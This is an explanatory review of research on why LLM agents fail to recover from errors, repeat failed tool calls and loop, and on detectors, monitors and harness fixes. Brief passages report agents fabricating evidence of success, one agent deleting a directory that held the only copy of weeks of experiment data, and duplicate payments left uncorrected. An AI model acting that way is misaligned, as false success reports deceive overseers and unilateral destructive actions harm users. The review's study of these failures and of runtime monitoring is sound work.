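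Agents succeed more often when they respond to error signals. In the Terminal-Bench study, visible error signals appeared in similar shares of successful (74%) and failed (72%) runs. Among runs with these signals, agents responded to at least one before lock-in in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. This comparison is correlational, and clearer signals or easier tasks could explain some of the gap.

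### Replans that keep the false belief

An agent that notices something is wrong must also identify the problem correctly to fix it. In Wang and colleagues' study, an agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs (31%). There was some response in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt. Four responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. The agent usually changed its next action but kept the belief that led to the failure.

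This brings the failure back because the model writes its new plan from the same context. Suppose the harness had prompted the Nova Pro agent to replan after ten turns of waiting. The context would still have indicated that Alex Turner had received the question, so a reasonable new plan would have been to send a reminder. The agent would probably have sent it in the same conversation with Mike Chen and gone back to waiting for Alex. To escape the loop, it would have had to check who had received the first message.

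An agent can also correct one false belief and leave another in place. *KEEPER* (2026) follows the written memory of an agent in a simulated house. In the memory, the agent was in the bathroom and a metal pot held an unknown substance. A new observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The memory update corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot. A later update made the location wrong again, although the agent was still in the kitchen.

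Agents waste a lot of work when they misdiagnose a problem. In 24% of the failed Terminal-Bench runs, the agent spent most of its time after lock-in repairing the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of all steps taken after lock-in and continued for a median of 21 steps. In another 15%, the agent mainly repeated an approach that had already failed. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually starting at or after lock-in.

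Returning the agent to an earlier state does not always remove the cause of an error. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it. Sampling might occasionally produce a different plan, but restoring the agent gives it no new reason to choose one. The remaining four runs had errors in state that several agents shared, which restoring one agent would not fix. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgements.

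The finding that no response fully removed an error is weak evidence of how often agents recover, because the method selected the error that led to the failure and passed over errors the agents had already repaired. In most of the 11 cases where Claude placed the fault later than the human annotators did, the agents had corrected the earlier error and then failed because of a different one.

### Errors that agents do correct

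To estimate how often agents recover, Duan and colleagues built ReInBench, a dataset of 1,259 successful and failed runs. They counted an error as corrected once the record showed that the error, or the obstacle it created, was gone, even if the agent never acknowledged the mistake or finished the task. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one.

By this definition, agents corrected 725 errors, or 51.7% of the total. They corrected 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. This difference may have causes other than the tasks themselves. GPT-5 performed all the web tasks in a different harness, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 performed the desktop tasks. The web records also lacked screenshots, which left less evidence that a correction had worked.

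On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 65.9%. The models often succeeded on different tasks. Of the tasks where at least one model corrected all its errors, all three did so on only 7.8%.

The median time from an error to its correction was two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Of the desktop errors that agents visibly recognised and then corrected, 73.3% were corrected within two steps of recognition. The slowest recovery took 78 steps. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent resolved the error without visibly recognising it. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for no reason and then choose the right product.

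After an agent had corrected an error, it corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. The agent may have learned something useful from the first correction, or some types of error may be easy to fix, so an agent that fixes one will usually fix the next.

Correcting only some of the errors was not associated with greater success. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they corrected every recorded error, 18.0% when they corrected only some, and 20.6% when they corrected none. A single remaining error can block a task, which may explain this pattern, but the tasks in which agents corrected every error may also have been easier. Two in five of those runs still failed.

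Errors also tend to cluster, although the simple formula for success over n steps assumes they are independent. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed runs by Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. On software repairs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. On command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. One error can cause the next, but a difficult part of a task can also produce several errors in a row.

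### Knowing about an error and fixing it

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, tested whether agents fail to recover only because they don't notice their errors, in which case pointing out the errors should be enough. They used 129 errors that agents had made in customer-service tasks, sequences of tool calls and everyday apps. They saved the history and environment immediately after each error, then had other models continue from that point. Each model tried four times, with a different amount of help each time.

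The table gives the share of runs in which the model corrected the error, followed by the share in which it fully recovered. To fully recover, the model also had to finish the task without damaging anything else and, in customer-service tasks, tell the user about the error.

| Help given | All 12 models | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% / 2% | 21% / 16% |
| Told that an earlier action was wrong | 2% / 2% | 21% / 15% |
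| Told which action was wrong | 2% / 2% | 27% / 16% |
| Given a repair plan | 11% / 5% | 43% / 27% |

Knowing about the error made almost no difference for most models. The repair plan helped much more because it described what the action had changed, how to undo those changes where possible, and when to involve the user. This suggests that many agents struggle to work out a repair even after someone else finds the error.

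Without a plan, GPT-6.1 Sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its customer-service runs, while no other model did so in more than 6%. When they had a plan, several models admitted errors but didn't correct them. For example, gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61% of its customer-service runs with a plan but corrected none of the errors.

The overall rates are low partly because Dokme and colleagues kept only errors that still needed repair, and many of these may have been impossible to fix. They demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 errors and proved that 15 had none. Of the 38 customer-service errors, 18 had a demonstrated fix, and GPT-6.1 Sol fully recovered from 13 of those 18 when it had a plan. Most of the models were also continuing another model's work, which may be harder than correcting their own.

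The researchers checked 30 of the tool-calling runs state by state. In nine, they could identify exactly when repair became impossible, and it was always when the agent took the wrong action. In another 14, the agent could still have fixed the error at the end of the run. Better error recognition could help in those 14 runs, but only a check before the action could have prevented the damage in the nine.

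### Why the measured rates differ

Small models can do much worse than the agents in ReInBench. Before developing a training method for recovery, Li and Cai measured how Qwen3-8B behaved on BFCL multi-turn and on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the runs and found errors in 83.7% of them. Qwen3-8B later corrected only 18.7% of its wrong steps, and it corrected all of them in just 14.2% of the runs with errors. That last share was 18.0% on BFCL but 3.4% on τ²-bench, where more than a quarter of the model's steps were wrong.

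The table sets these results beside the others. The rates answer different questions, so they do not rank the agents.

| Study | Agents | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Six multi-agent systems, failed runs only | Runs in which a response fully removed the error behind the failure | 0% |
| Duan and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 | Errors resolved by the end of the run | 51.7% |
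| Li and Cai | Qwen3-8B | Wrong steps later corrected by a confirmed remedy | 18.7% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Several Claude, GPT, Gemini and open models | Runs that solved the task after a first mistake | 30.5% |
| Dokme and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol, without help | Saved errors corrected after another agent's work | 21% |

The correction rate is lower in the 95 failed runs than in ReInBench partly because the sample contains only failures. In ReInBench, agents corrected an average of 71.9% of the errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones, so studying only failures would lower the rate considerably, but not to zero. The rest of the difference probably comes mostly from selecting the error that caused the failure in each run. In 16 of the 95 runs, the agents also lost their chance to recover because the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the harness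 then submitted an answer that no agent had written.

Models differ widely in how often they correct the same errors. In Dokme and colleagues' study, Qwen3-235B corrected 1% of the saved errors without help and GPT-6.1 Sol corrected 21%, although only Qwen3-235B's figure includes the everyday apps. Qwen3-8B's low rate therefore may not be typical of leading models.

How often agents correct their errors depends on the task, because some environments expose errors and others do not. Rahman and colleagues found that agents repairing software overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks. A failing test can force the agent to change its code even if it never identifies the original mistake, and a passing test confirms the repair. On command-line tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference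 to weaker feedback, though the two groups of runs also differed in their models and harnesses.

The measured recovery rate depends on how errors and recoveries are defined. If ReInBench counted only recoveries in which the agent visibly recognised its error, its rate would fall from 51.7% to 39.4%. Li and Cai's judge was stricter, because it required the agent to act to fix the error and the record to confirm that the fix had worked. It also counted each wrong step separately, so an error that an agent repeated five times and never fixed could count as five failures, whereas ReInBench groups repeated failed attempts into one error.

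A time limit has a similar effect. *GTAGym* (2026), a benchmark of video game tasks, allows agents ten decisions to recover after the first error and counts inconclusive cases as failures. It reports recovery in 179 of 565 cases (31.7%). Some of the slower recoveries in ReInBench would have exceeded that limit.

Treating task success as proof that the agent corrected its error can hide errors it never fixed. In 40 of the 84 runs where open models completed Dokme and colleagues' everyday app tasks, the original error remained, and some of these errors were duplicate payments. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The benchmark counted the task as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks.

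## Why agents repeat actions that failed

After a tool call fails, the harness normally adds the call and its error message to the context and asks the model to continue. The error message should steer the model towards a different action, but the context also contains the exact text of the failed call, and language models tend to copy text already in their context. Experiments have found that the record of an earlier call can either cause an agent to repeat the call or prevent it from doing so.

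### Corrective gain

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how the record of a failure affects six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The main test used a simulated office with tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Gumaan made each failed call by altering a correct one, for example by leaving out a required argument or making a tool's name plural. All six models therefore faced the same kinds of failure.

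Corrective gain is the change in the log-probability of the failed call once the context includes its failure:

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C + failure)

Here a is the failed call, C is the context before the attempt, and "C + failure" is that context with the call and its error message added. The gain is positive if this addition makes a repeat less likely, as the harness's designers intended, and negative if it makes a repeat more likely.

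The gain was negative for all six models and averaged −17.4. These are natural logarithms, so a gain of −17.4 means the call became about 35 million times as likely. The factor is so large because the models were extremely unlikely to write that exact string before the attempt. Spread evenly over the call's tokens, the increase makes each token about 2.8 times as likely.

Among four candidate actions (the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls), the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

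Gumaan also checked what the models would write if they always chose the most likely next token. They never produced the failed call before the attempt, but afterwards they reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases on average. SmolLM2-135M did so in 43% of cases, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did, although the call became more likely in both.

### Copying and meaning

The models might have repeated the call because they misunderstood the error message, or because the call's text was there to copy. To separate these explanations, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. The effect then splits into two terms:

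−G = copying term + meaning term

- **Copying term:** the rise in the call's log-probability when the context gains the call and a neutral reply.
- **Meaning term:** the further change when the error message replaces the neutral reply.

The copying term averaged 14.5 and the meaning term 2.8, so the presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect. If the error message had discouraged repeats, the meaning term would have been negative. It was positive, perhaps because many error messages name the tool and the argument again.

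In a second test, three of the models had to repair Python programs. The gain was again about −1 per token, but the meaning term was slightly negative. The error output made the models slightly less likely to write the same program again, but copying had a much larger effect.

Copying also made the correct call more likely, because the correct call shares most of its text with the failed one. But the correct call's log-probability rose by only 4.3, which was 13.1 less than the increase for the failed call. When the context showed the same call failing twice instead of once, the failed call's log-probability rose by another 3.3. An instruction not to repeat failed calls made almost no difference.

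The effect weakened with size in the SmolLM2 family, where the gain was −23.9 for the smallest model, −18.6 for the middle one and −13.9 for the largest. A line fitted to all six models would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but that point ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out, so Gumaan doesn't treat it as a prediction. These results don't show whether the record of a failure has the same effect on the much larger models behind most commercial agents.

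### A history full of failures

The record of a failed action could also harm an agent that never repeats it. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) examined this in ALFWorld's household tasks. They defined error token density as the share of tokens in an agent's history that come from failed actions and their error messages.

Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of tasks when this density was zero, between 11.7% and 16.7% when it was above zero but below 40%, and 6.7% when it was 40% or more. This is only a correlation. Hard tasks cause more errors and are also completed less often, and a stuck agent keeps adding failures until it runs out of turns.

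To isolate the effect of the record, Wang, An and their co-authors continued unfinished runs from the same state, with the same number of actions left. They added failed actions to some histories and neutral turns of the same length to others. The failed actions were ones that changed nothing in the environment. The table shows by how many percentage points each addition lowered the success rate when made a quarter of the way through a run.

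| Turns added | Loss from failed actions | Loss from neutral turns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 2.6 |

Halfway through a run, the difference was 2.0 to 3.0 points. The content of the failures therefore reduced performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than a longer history alone did. This is far less than the gap of at least 23 points between runs with no failures and runs with some. Much of the added loss from two or three failures came from the extra length, since adding more neutral turns also increased the loss.

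Deleting failures from existing histories produced larger changes. Success rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points when Wang and colleagues deleted the latest failure, and by 13.6 to 20.0 points when they deleted the latest two. These figures do not isolate the effect of the failures' content, because deletion also shortens the history and only runs with at least two failures could contribute to the second result. An agent's own failures may still be more harmful than the inserted ones.

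The correlation also holds for larger models. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5% of runs without an error and 33.3% of runs with one. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 78.1% and 27.8%. The controlled effect was much smaller, so most of each gap could have other causes.

### When a summary replaces the history

A long history may not fit in a model's context, so many harnesses replace older steps with a summary. The agent can then lose the record of calls that worked. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied the consequences on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into tasks the agent solves through a series of tool calls.

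The study counted a loop whenever the agent repeated an earlier call with the same arguments and received the same result. In one run, Qwen3-8B was counting clusters of servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same location each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. The search worked correctly, so this kind of loop differs from repeating a call that returned an error.

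When the history passed 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and the model summarised everything in between. The share of Qwen3-8B's runs with at least one loop rose from 29.0% with the full history to 57.3% with summaries, and its success rate fell from 31.7% to 25.1%. When the model summarised at 2,048 tokens instead, 64.7% of runs had at least one loop.

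Most of the other models also looped more:

| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

The Gemini models finished their tasks in fewer steps, so Chen and colleagues summarised their histories once they reached 1,400 tokens. Many runs were still too short to need a summary. On the 139 tasks where Gemini 3.1 Pro's history was summarised, its loop rate was 61.9%, compared with 33.1% on the same tasks with the full history. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of summarising, because runs that loop grow longer and so are more likely to be summarised.

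In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues varied only whether the context included the record of the latest completed call. They took 300 points from Qwen3-8B's summarised runs and had the model choose its next action eight times at each point. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

A one-line statement of the call and its result reduced repetition almost as much as the original record. At another set of points, where the agent had looped, Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with the one-line statement, and 43.3% with neither.

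Over whole runs, however, summaries that listed past actions did not prevent loops. Qwen3-8B looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs with these summaries, about as often as with ordinary ones. Missing records cannot explain some loops, because in 25.2% of the summarised runs the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that a summary had replaced.

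Even a small chance of a repeat at each step adds up over a run. If an agent had a 3.3% chance of repeating a call at each of 12 independent steps, about a third of its runs would contain a repeat. A record can therefore prevent most immediate repeats and still leave many runs with a loop, so Chen and colleagues also train the model to avoid repeating calls.

### Why a record can both cause and prevent repeats

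Adding a record made the small models more likely to repeat a failed action, while Qwen3-8B became more likely to do so when a record was removed. These results look less contradictory in light of another of Gumaan's tests, in which Qwen2.5-0.5B worked through 24 office tasks and made its own mistakes.

When the agent had the usual record in its context, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier one. When the harness deleted each failed step, the figure rose to 80%. Deleting the step restored the context that had led to the failure, and the model always chose the most likely next token, so it made the same choice again. The first failure in a run cannot be a repeat, so a run of five identical failures has a repeat rate of 80%.

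| Test | Who chose the call | Measure | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumaan, six small models | The researcher | Probability of the failed call among four candidates | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Gumaan, Qwen2.5-0.5B | The agent | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure | 80% | 31% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | The agent | Samples that repeated the latest completed call | 48.8% | 3.3% |

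In both tests where the agent had chosen the call itself, removing the record increased repeats, even for a model with half a billion parameters and for calls that had failed. The record's effect most likely depends on how probable the call was to begin with. An agent that chose a call once will probably choose it again in the same context, unless something shows that it has already tried. In Gumaan's first test, the models would not have written the failed calls unprompted, so the record introduced a mistake they were otherwise unlikely to make.

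Chen and colleagues examined 150 points where Qwen3-8B had looped by repeating an earlier call. When given only the history from before it first ran the call, the model chose that call in 73.7% of samples. The rate fell to 4.9% immediately after the call, then rose to 16.5% by the point where the agent had looped, even though the full record was in the context.

Whether a call succeeded also affects whether the agent repeats it, because after a failed call the agent still needs the answer. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen3-8B only that it had proposed a call, it chose the call as often as before, but the rate fell to 29.0% when they also told it what the call would return. The model could also distinguish finished work from work worth repeating. It repeated a call in 51.7% of samples with the record present when the same call had earlier returned a different result, which made checking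 again reasonable.

Gumaan also showed the small models a reply indicating that the altered call had succeeded. The call's log-probability rose by an average of 16.6, almost as much as the 17.4 with an error message, so these models were copying the call whatever its result.

Size may explain some of the remaining difference, since Qwen3-8B has almost five times as many parameters as the largest model Gumaan tested. But the models also differ in their training, and neither study ran the same test on both groups.

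Deleting a failed step from the context removes text the model might copy, but also the evidence that the agent has tried the action. Gumaan concludes that the context must change after a failure in some way other than the addition of the failed call.

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found something similar with GPT-4o, an older but much more capable model. GPT-4o had to open a simulated mechanical puzzle with four interlocking parts, and succeeded in 23.3% of trials when the reported outcomes of its actions were accurate. When Zenkri and Brock reversed each reported outcome with a probability of 40%, the success rate was 2.85 times as high and GPT-4o repeated sequences of actions less often.

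The false reports may have unexpectedly helped the agent solve the puzzle by varying the context enough to interrupt its loops. However, the link between fewer loops and greater success is a correlation, and each success rate comes from only 30 trials.

### Recovery on harder tasks

An agent can fail to find a better step even when it has a complete record of the steps it has taken. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes et al., 2026) tests models on a game in which the player travels from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. At each step, the model sees up to 50 links and a list of every page it has visited. It loses if it has not reached the target page after 30 steps. The shortest route is three or four links in easy games and seven or eight in hard ones.

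The study counted a loop whenever the model visited a page more than once, and a recovery if the model went on to win. This definition of a loop is broad, because going back to try a different link can be sensible.

Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of easy games and won 62% of those. It looped in 86% of hard games and won only 10% of those. Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92% of hard games and won 12% of those. Ziomek and colleagues also give Claude's recovery rate as 1%, but that cannot be right. Claude won 18% of hard games, and only 8% of hard games had no loop, so it must have won at least 10% of hard games despite looping.

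Models that loop equally often can differ in how well they recover. In games of medium difficulty, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped 73% of the time, but Kimi K2 won 29% of those games and Llama won 17%. Newer models are now available.

Loops may not have caused all of the losses behind the fall in recovery. A hard game leaves fewer spare steps for a detour, and the model is more likely to lose it even without a loop. Losing can also lead to loops, since a losing game always lasts the full 30 steps and gives the model more chances to revisit a page. This helps explain why Gemini 3 Pro won every hard game in which it did not loop.

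In one easy game, Gemini 3 Pro had to reach the page on Ionides, a Greek family of art collectors in Britain. At step 9 it was on the page for the Parthenon and chose Athens, reasoning that this would lead to London and the British Museum. At step 15 it was back on that page and chose Athens again for the same reason. At step 26 it was there again, but it recognised the loop, chose Ephesus and went on to win.

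Ziomek and colleagues read the reasoning from 18 games each by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 and found loops in about two-thirds of the games. The models nearly always acknowledged that they had returned to a page, but often kept moving between neighbouring pages until they ran out of steps. They could see from the list of visited pages that a route had not worked, but they still had to work out which other link would bring them closer to the target.

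## Detecting and stopping loops

An agent can acknowledge that it is repeating itself and still continue, so many harnesses use ordinary code to detect loops. The code compares each step with earlier ones and intervenes when it finds a repeat. Detectors differ in what they compare, which determines which loops they miss and which useful work they interrupt.

### Rules for detecting a loop

In these five rules, a_t is the tool call at step t and o_t is its result.

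- **Step cap:** end the run when t reaches a fixed limit N.
- **Identical streak:** add 1 to a counter if a_t is the same as the previous call, and otherwise reset the counter to 1. Flag the run when the counter reaches K.
- **Window match:** flag the run if a_t is the same as any of the last W calls.
- **Call and result match:** flag the run if a_t and o_t are both the same as at some earlier step.
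- **No progress:** add 1 to a counter if o_t contains nothing new, and otherwise reset the counter to 0. Flag the run when the counter reaches S.

The streak and window rules need only the call, so they can stop a repeat before it runs. The last two rules need the result, so they detect a repeat only after it has run. This delay hardly matters for a repeated search, but a repeated payment may already have gone through.

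Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, use a streak rule with two thresholds:

1. Compare each call with the previous one. If the tool and the arguments are exactly the same, the streak continues. Otherwise a new streak begins.
2. When a streak reaches five calls, add a reminder to the context. If the calls keep failing, the reminder tells the model to read the error and try something different. Otherwise, it tells the model that it already has the result and should move on.
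3. If eight identical calls in a row have failed, end the run.
4. End any run that reaches 300 steps.

The model gets one reminder per streak, and a call that keeps succeeding can repeat until the agent reaches the step cap. Fan and colleagues kept this detector on in every experiment, so their results do not measure how much it helps. OpenHands uses a higher threshold. According to Chen and colleagues, it flags an agent when the same action has returned the same result four times in a row.

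Rules that compare tool calls would have missed the 81 turns the Nova Pro agent spent waiting for a colleague, because those turns were text replies. Of the five rules, only the step cap also covers turns without a tool call.

### A ten-step trace

Suppose an agent is preparing a website for release. It first tries to read a missing file, then alternates between two useless lookups, and finally checks on a build that is making progress.

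| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read "settings.txt" | File not found |
| 2 | Read "settings.txt" | File not found |
| 3 | Read "settings.txt" | File not found |
| 4 | Search for "port" | No matches |
| 5 | List the "src" folder | 3 files |
| 6 | Search for "port" | No matches |
| 7 | List the "src" folder | 3 files |
| 8 | Get the build status | 40% complete |
| 9 | Get the build status | 70% complete |
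| 10 | Get the build status | Finished |

The next table applies the rules with low thresholds, so that they have a chance to act within ten steps.

| Rule | Identical streak (steps 1–3) | Alternation (steps 4–7) | Status poll (steps 8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step cap, N = 300 | Misses | Misses | Leaves alone |
| Identical streak, K = 3 | Catches at step 3 | Misses | Wrongly flags at step 10 |
| Window match, W = 4 | Catches at step 2 | Catches at step 6 | Wrongly flags at step 9 |
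| Call and result match | Catches at step 2 | Catches at step 6 | Leaves alone |
| No progress, S = 2 | Catches at step 3 | Catches at step 7 | Leaves alone |

The streak rule misses the alternation because each call differs from the one before it. With Fan and colleagues' thresholds, it would do nothing here, since the longest streak is three. Lowering the step cap would not help much either. A cap of nine would end the run just before the agent learned that the build had finished.

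The rule that compares both the call and the result looks best in this trace, but small changes to the trace would make it fail. If the build had been 40% complete at both step 8 and step 9, the rule would have wrongly flagged step 9. If the "file not found" message had included the time, every result would have been different and the rule would have missed the first loop. A developer can fix the first problem by making the status tool wait until something changes, and the second by removing timestamps before comparing results.

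An alarm that flagged similar calls as well as exact repeats would go off in most of Qwen3-8B's runs in CodeGym, and more often in successful runs than in failed ones. Chen and colleagues tested several such definitions of a loop on this benchmark of coding problems solved through tool calls. With the full history in context, 28.6% of runs contained an exact loop, and the odds of failure were 1.6 times as high in those runs as in the others. Near-duplicates, where the agent used the same tool with different arguments and got the same result or changed the arguments only slightly, appeared in 75.7% of runs, and the odds of failure were about a third lower in those runs than in the others.

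Switching back and forth between two sets of arguments was a stronger warning sign, with about three times the odds of failure, but it occurred in only 3.3% of runs. These are all correlations from one small model on one benchmark.

### Monitoring step data

A statistical monitor learns what healthy runs look like and raises an alarm when a run departs from them for long enough, so it does not need a definition of a loop. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested one on 2,823 runs by agents built on Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

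The monitor combines several echo state networks, a type of small neural network whose internal state carries traces of earlier steps. It learns only from healthy runs. It then uses CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, to decide when to raise an alarm. In its standard form, CUSUM updates a running total at each step:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t measures how unusual the step is and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when the running total S_t exceeds a threshold h. With invented values of k = 1 and h = 4, a single step with z = 4 raises the total to only 3, and a few ordinary steps bring it back to zero. Five steps in a row with z = 2 raise it to 5 and trigger the alarm. The method suits loops because each step may look harmless and only the accumulation is unusual.

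With false alarms limited to 5%, the monitor detected 71% of failures. These failures included loops, cascading tool errors, fabricated results and drift away from the goal, so 71% is not the detection rate for loops alone. If one run in ten fails and the 5% limit applies to healthy runs, about 39% of alarms would be false. That rate is tolerable if an alarm triggers a quick check, but too high for ending runs automatically.

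The whole system takes about 200 microseconds per step, roughly a thousandth of the time a second model needs to judge the step. But it has to be recalibrated for each deployment. Its score for ranking failed runs as more unusual than healthy ones was 0.527 without recalibration, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.885 with it.

Checking the answer directly worked better than the monitor. The same work tested code that recalculated the agent's stated total from its tool results and checked whether the agent had made every required call. This caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. In that comparison, the monitor caught 54% with a false-alarm rate of 17%. But a direct check only works when the developer knows in advance which calls the task requires and how to calculate the answer.

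### Loops built into the program

Even if the model doesn't tend to repeat itself, the program around it can contain a loop with no effective limit. For example, an assistant published by NVIDIA calls its model inside a loop that has no fixed end. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the line "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again. If the model keeps returning empty answers, the program keeps running, and the context gets longer and more expensive with each call.

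Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, found this case with IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for "infinite agentic loops" by reading a project's code without running it. IAL-Scan works as follows:

1. It translates code written for eight agent frameworks into common records of model calls, tool calls, stored data, limits and exits.
2. It joins these records into a graph and finds the cycles, which are paths that can lead back to where they started.
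3. It keeps the cycles that an agent can enter and that repeat costly calls or keep adding to stored data.
4. It discards a cycle if an effective limit covers the whole of it.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, filters out likely false alarms.

The fourth step is the hardest because a limit may exist in the wrong place. Suppose a program lets an agent take ten turns, then has an evaluator judge the answer and restart the agent if the answer is poor. The ten-turn limit does not stop the outer cycle. If the program also limited the evaluator to five attempts, the total could not exceed 50 turns. An exit that depends on the model, such as "stop when the model requests no more tools", is not an effective limit either.

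IAL-Scan reported 74 problems across 6,549 repositories. Two researchers reviewed them independently, and the team confirmed 68 in 47 projects. The most common were unlimited retries (17), unlimited repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14). In the six false alarms, the loop had a limit, but it was hard to find, for example because it was a framework's default setting.

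The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the repositories, but the true share is probably higher. Hou and colleagues found seven more cases when they reviewed the alerts of two other methods. The language model filter is also inconsistent, and two repeat runs found only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases. These faults in code could let a loop run indefinitely, but the count does not measure how often any of them has done so in use.

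A firm cap on the outermost cycle would bound all of these loops, but an agent could still waste every step up to the cap. IAL-Scan excludes this problem because no one can predict it from reading the code.

### Blocking, reminding and ending the run

Once a harness can detect loops, the simplest response is to block duplicate calls. Chen and colleagues tested this and other training-free responses on Qwen3-8B, with summaries replacing the older parts of the model's history. They used the same 300 tasks to test each response.

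| Response | Runs with a loop | Steps per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 15.0 | 25.1% |
| Refuse duplicate calls | 46.7% | 14.7 | 25.3% |
| Remind the model | 58.7% | 14.9 | 23.7% |
| Have the model critique itself | 55.3% | 14.6 | 24.3% |
| End the run | 57.3% | 13.1 | 21.7% |
| Choose words more randomly | 63.3% | 17.0 | 29.3% |
| Penalise repeated words | 65.7% | 16.9 | 29.0% |

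Each response was tested in only one run through the tasks, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The loop rate is also an unfair test of reminders, self-critique and ending the run, because these act only after a detector has found the agent stuck, when the run will normally already contain a loop. The number of steps is more informative, and reminders and self-critique barely reduced it.

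The 46.7% figure for refusing duplicates includes calls that the harness refused to run. Counting only calls that did run, 5.7% of runs contained a loop. The blocker therefore kept most loops from running, but it did not get the agent to try something else. The agent proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker.

The blocker also stops useful repeats. In the ordinary runs, 29.9% of repeated calls returned something new. It returns the earlier result and a warning instead of running the call again, so in the ten-step trace the agent would never have learned that the build had finished. Exempting tools whose results change over time would avoid this.

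Ending a run when the agent loops saves steps but also stops some agents that would have recovered. Ending runs at the first repeat would lose few successes for Qwen3-8B, which completed 15% of the tasks in which it looped, but many for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which completed 52%. There is therefore more reason to start with a gentler intervention when the agent is better.

### Changing what the model reads after a failure

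Other remedies change the record of the failed call, because keeping its exact text can make small models more likely to repeat the call. Gumaan compared several of these remedies using Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 office tasks, with at most six steps per task.

| What changed after a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
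| Nothing (call and error stay) | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Added "do not repeat" instruction | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Description replaced the call | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Software banned the failed text | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Description and ban together | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Harness deleted the failed step | 80% | 67% | 33% |

The harness writes the description from its own error data, without an extra model call. It describes what went wrong without quoting the call, for example that an attempt to create an event failed because an argument had the wrong format.

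The ban applies while the model is writing. If the text so far matches all but the last token of a failed call, the software sets the probability of that last token to zero. Blocking the first token instead would often block the corrected call too, because the two calls often begin the same way.

In a test of only 24 tasks, the ban produced a statistically clear reduction in repeats, both alone and with the description. For the description alone, the uncertainty range just includes no effect. A controlled test on six small models gives stronger evidence for the description, which removed 76% of the increase in the failed call's probability. In a further test on some of these models, a note saying only that an attempt had failed worked at least as well. Leaving out the text of the call therefore seems to matter more than the wording that replaces it.

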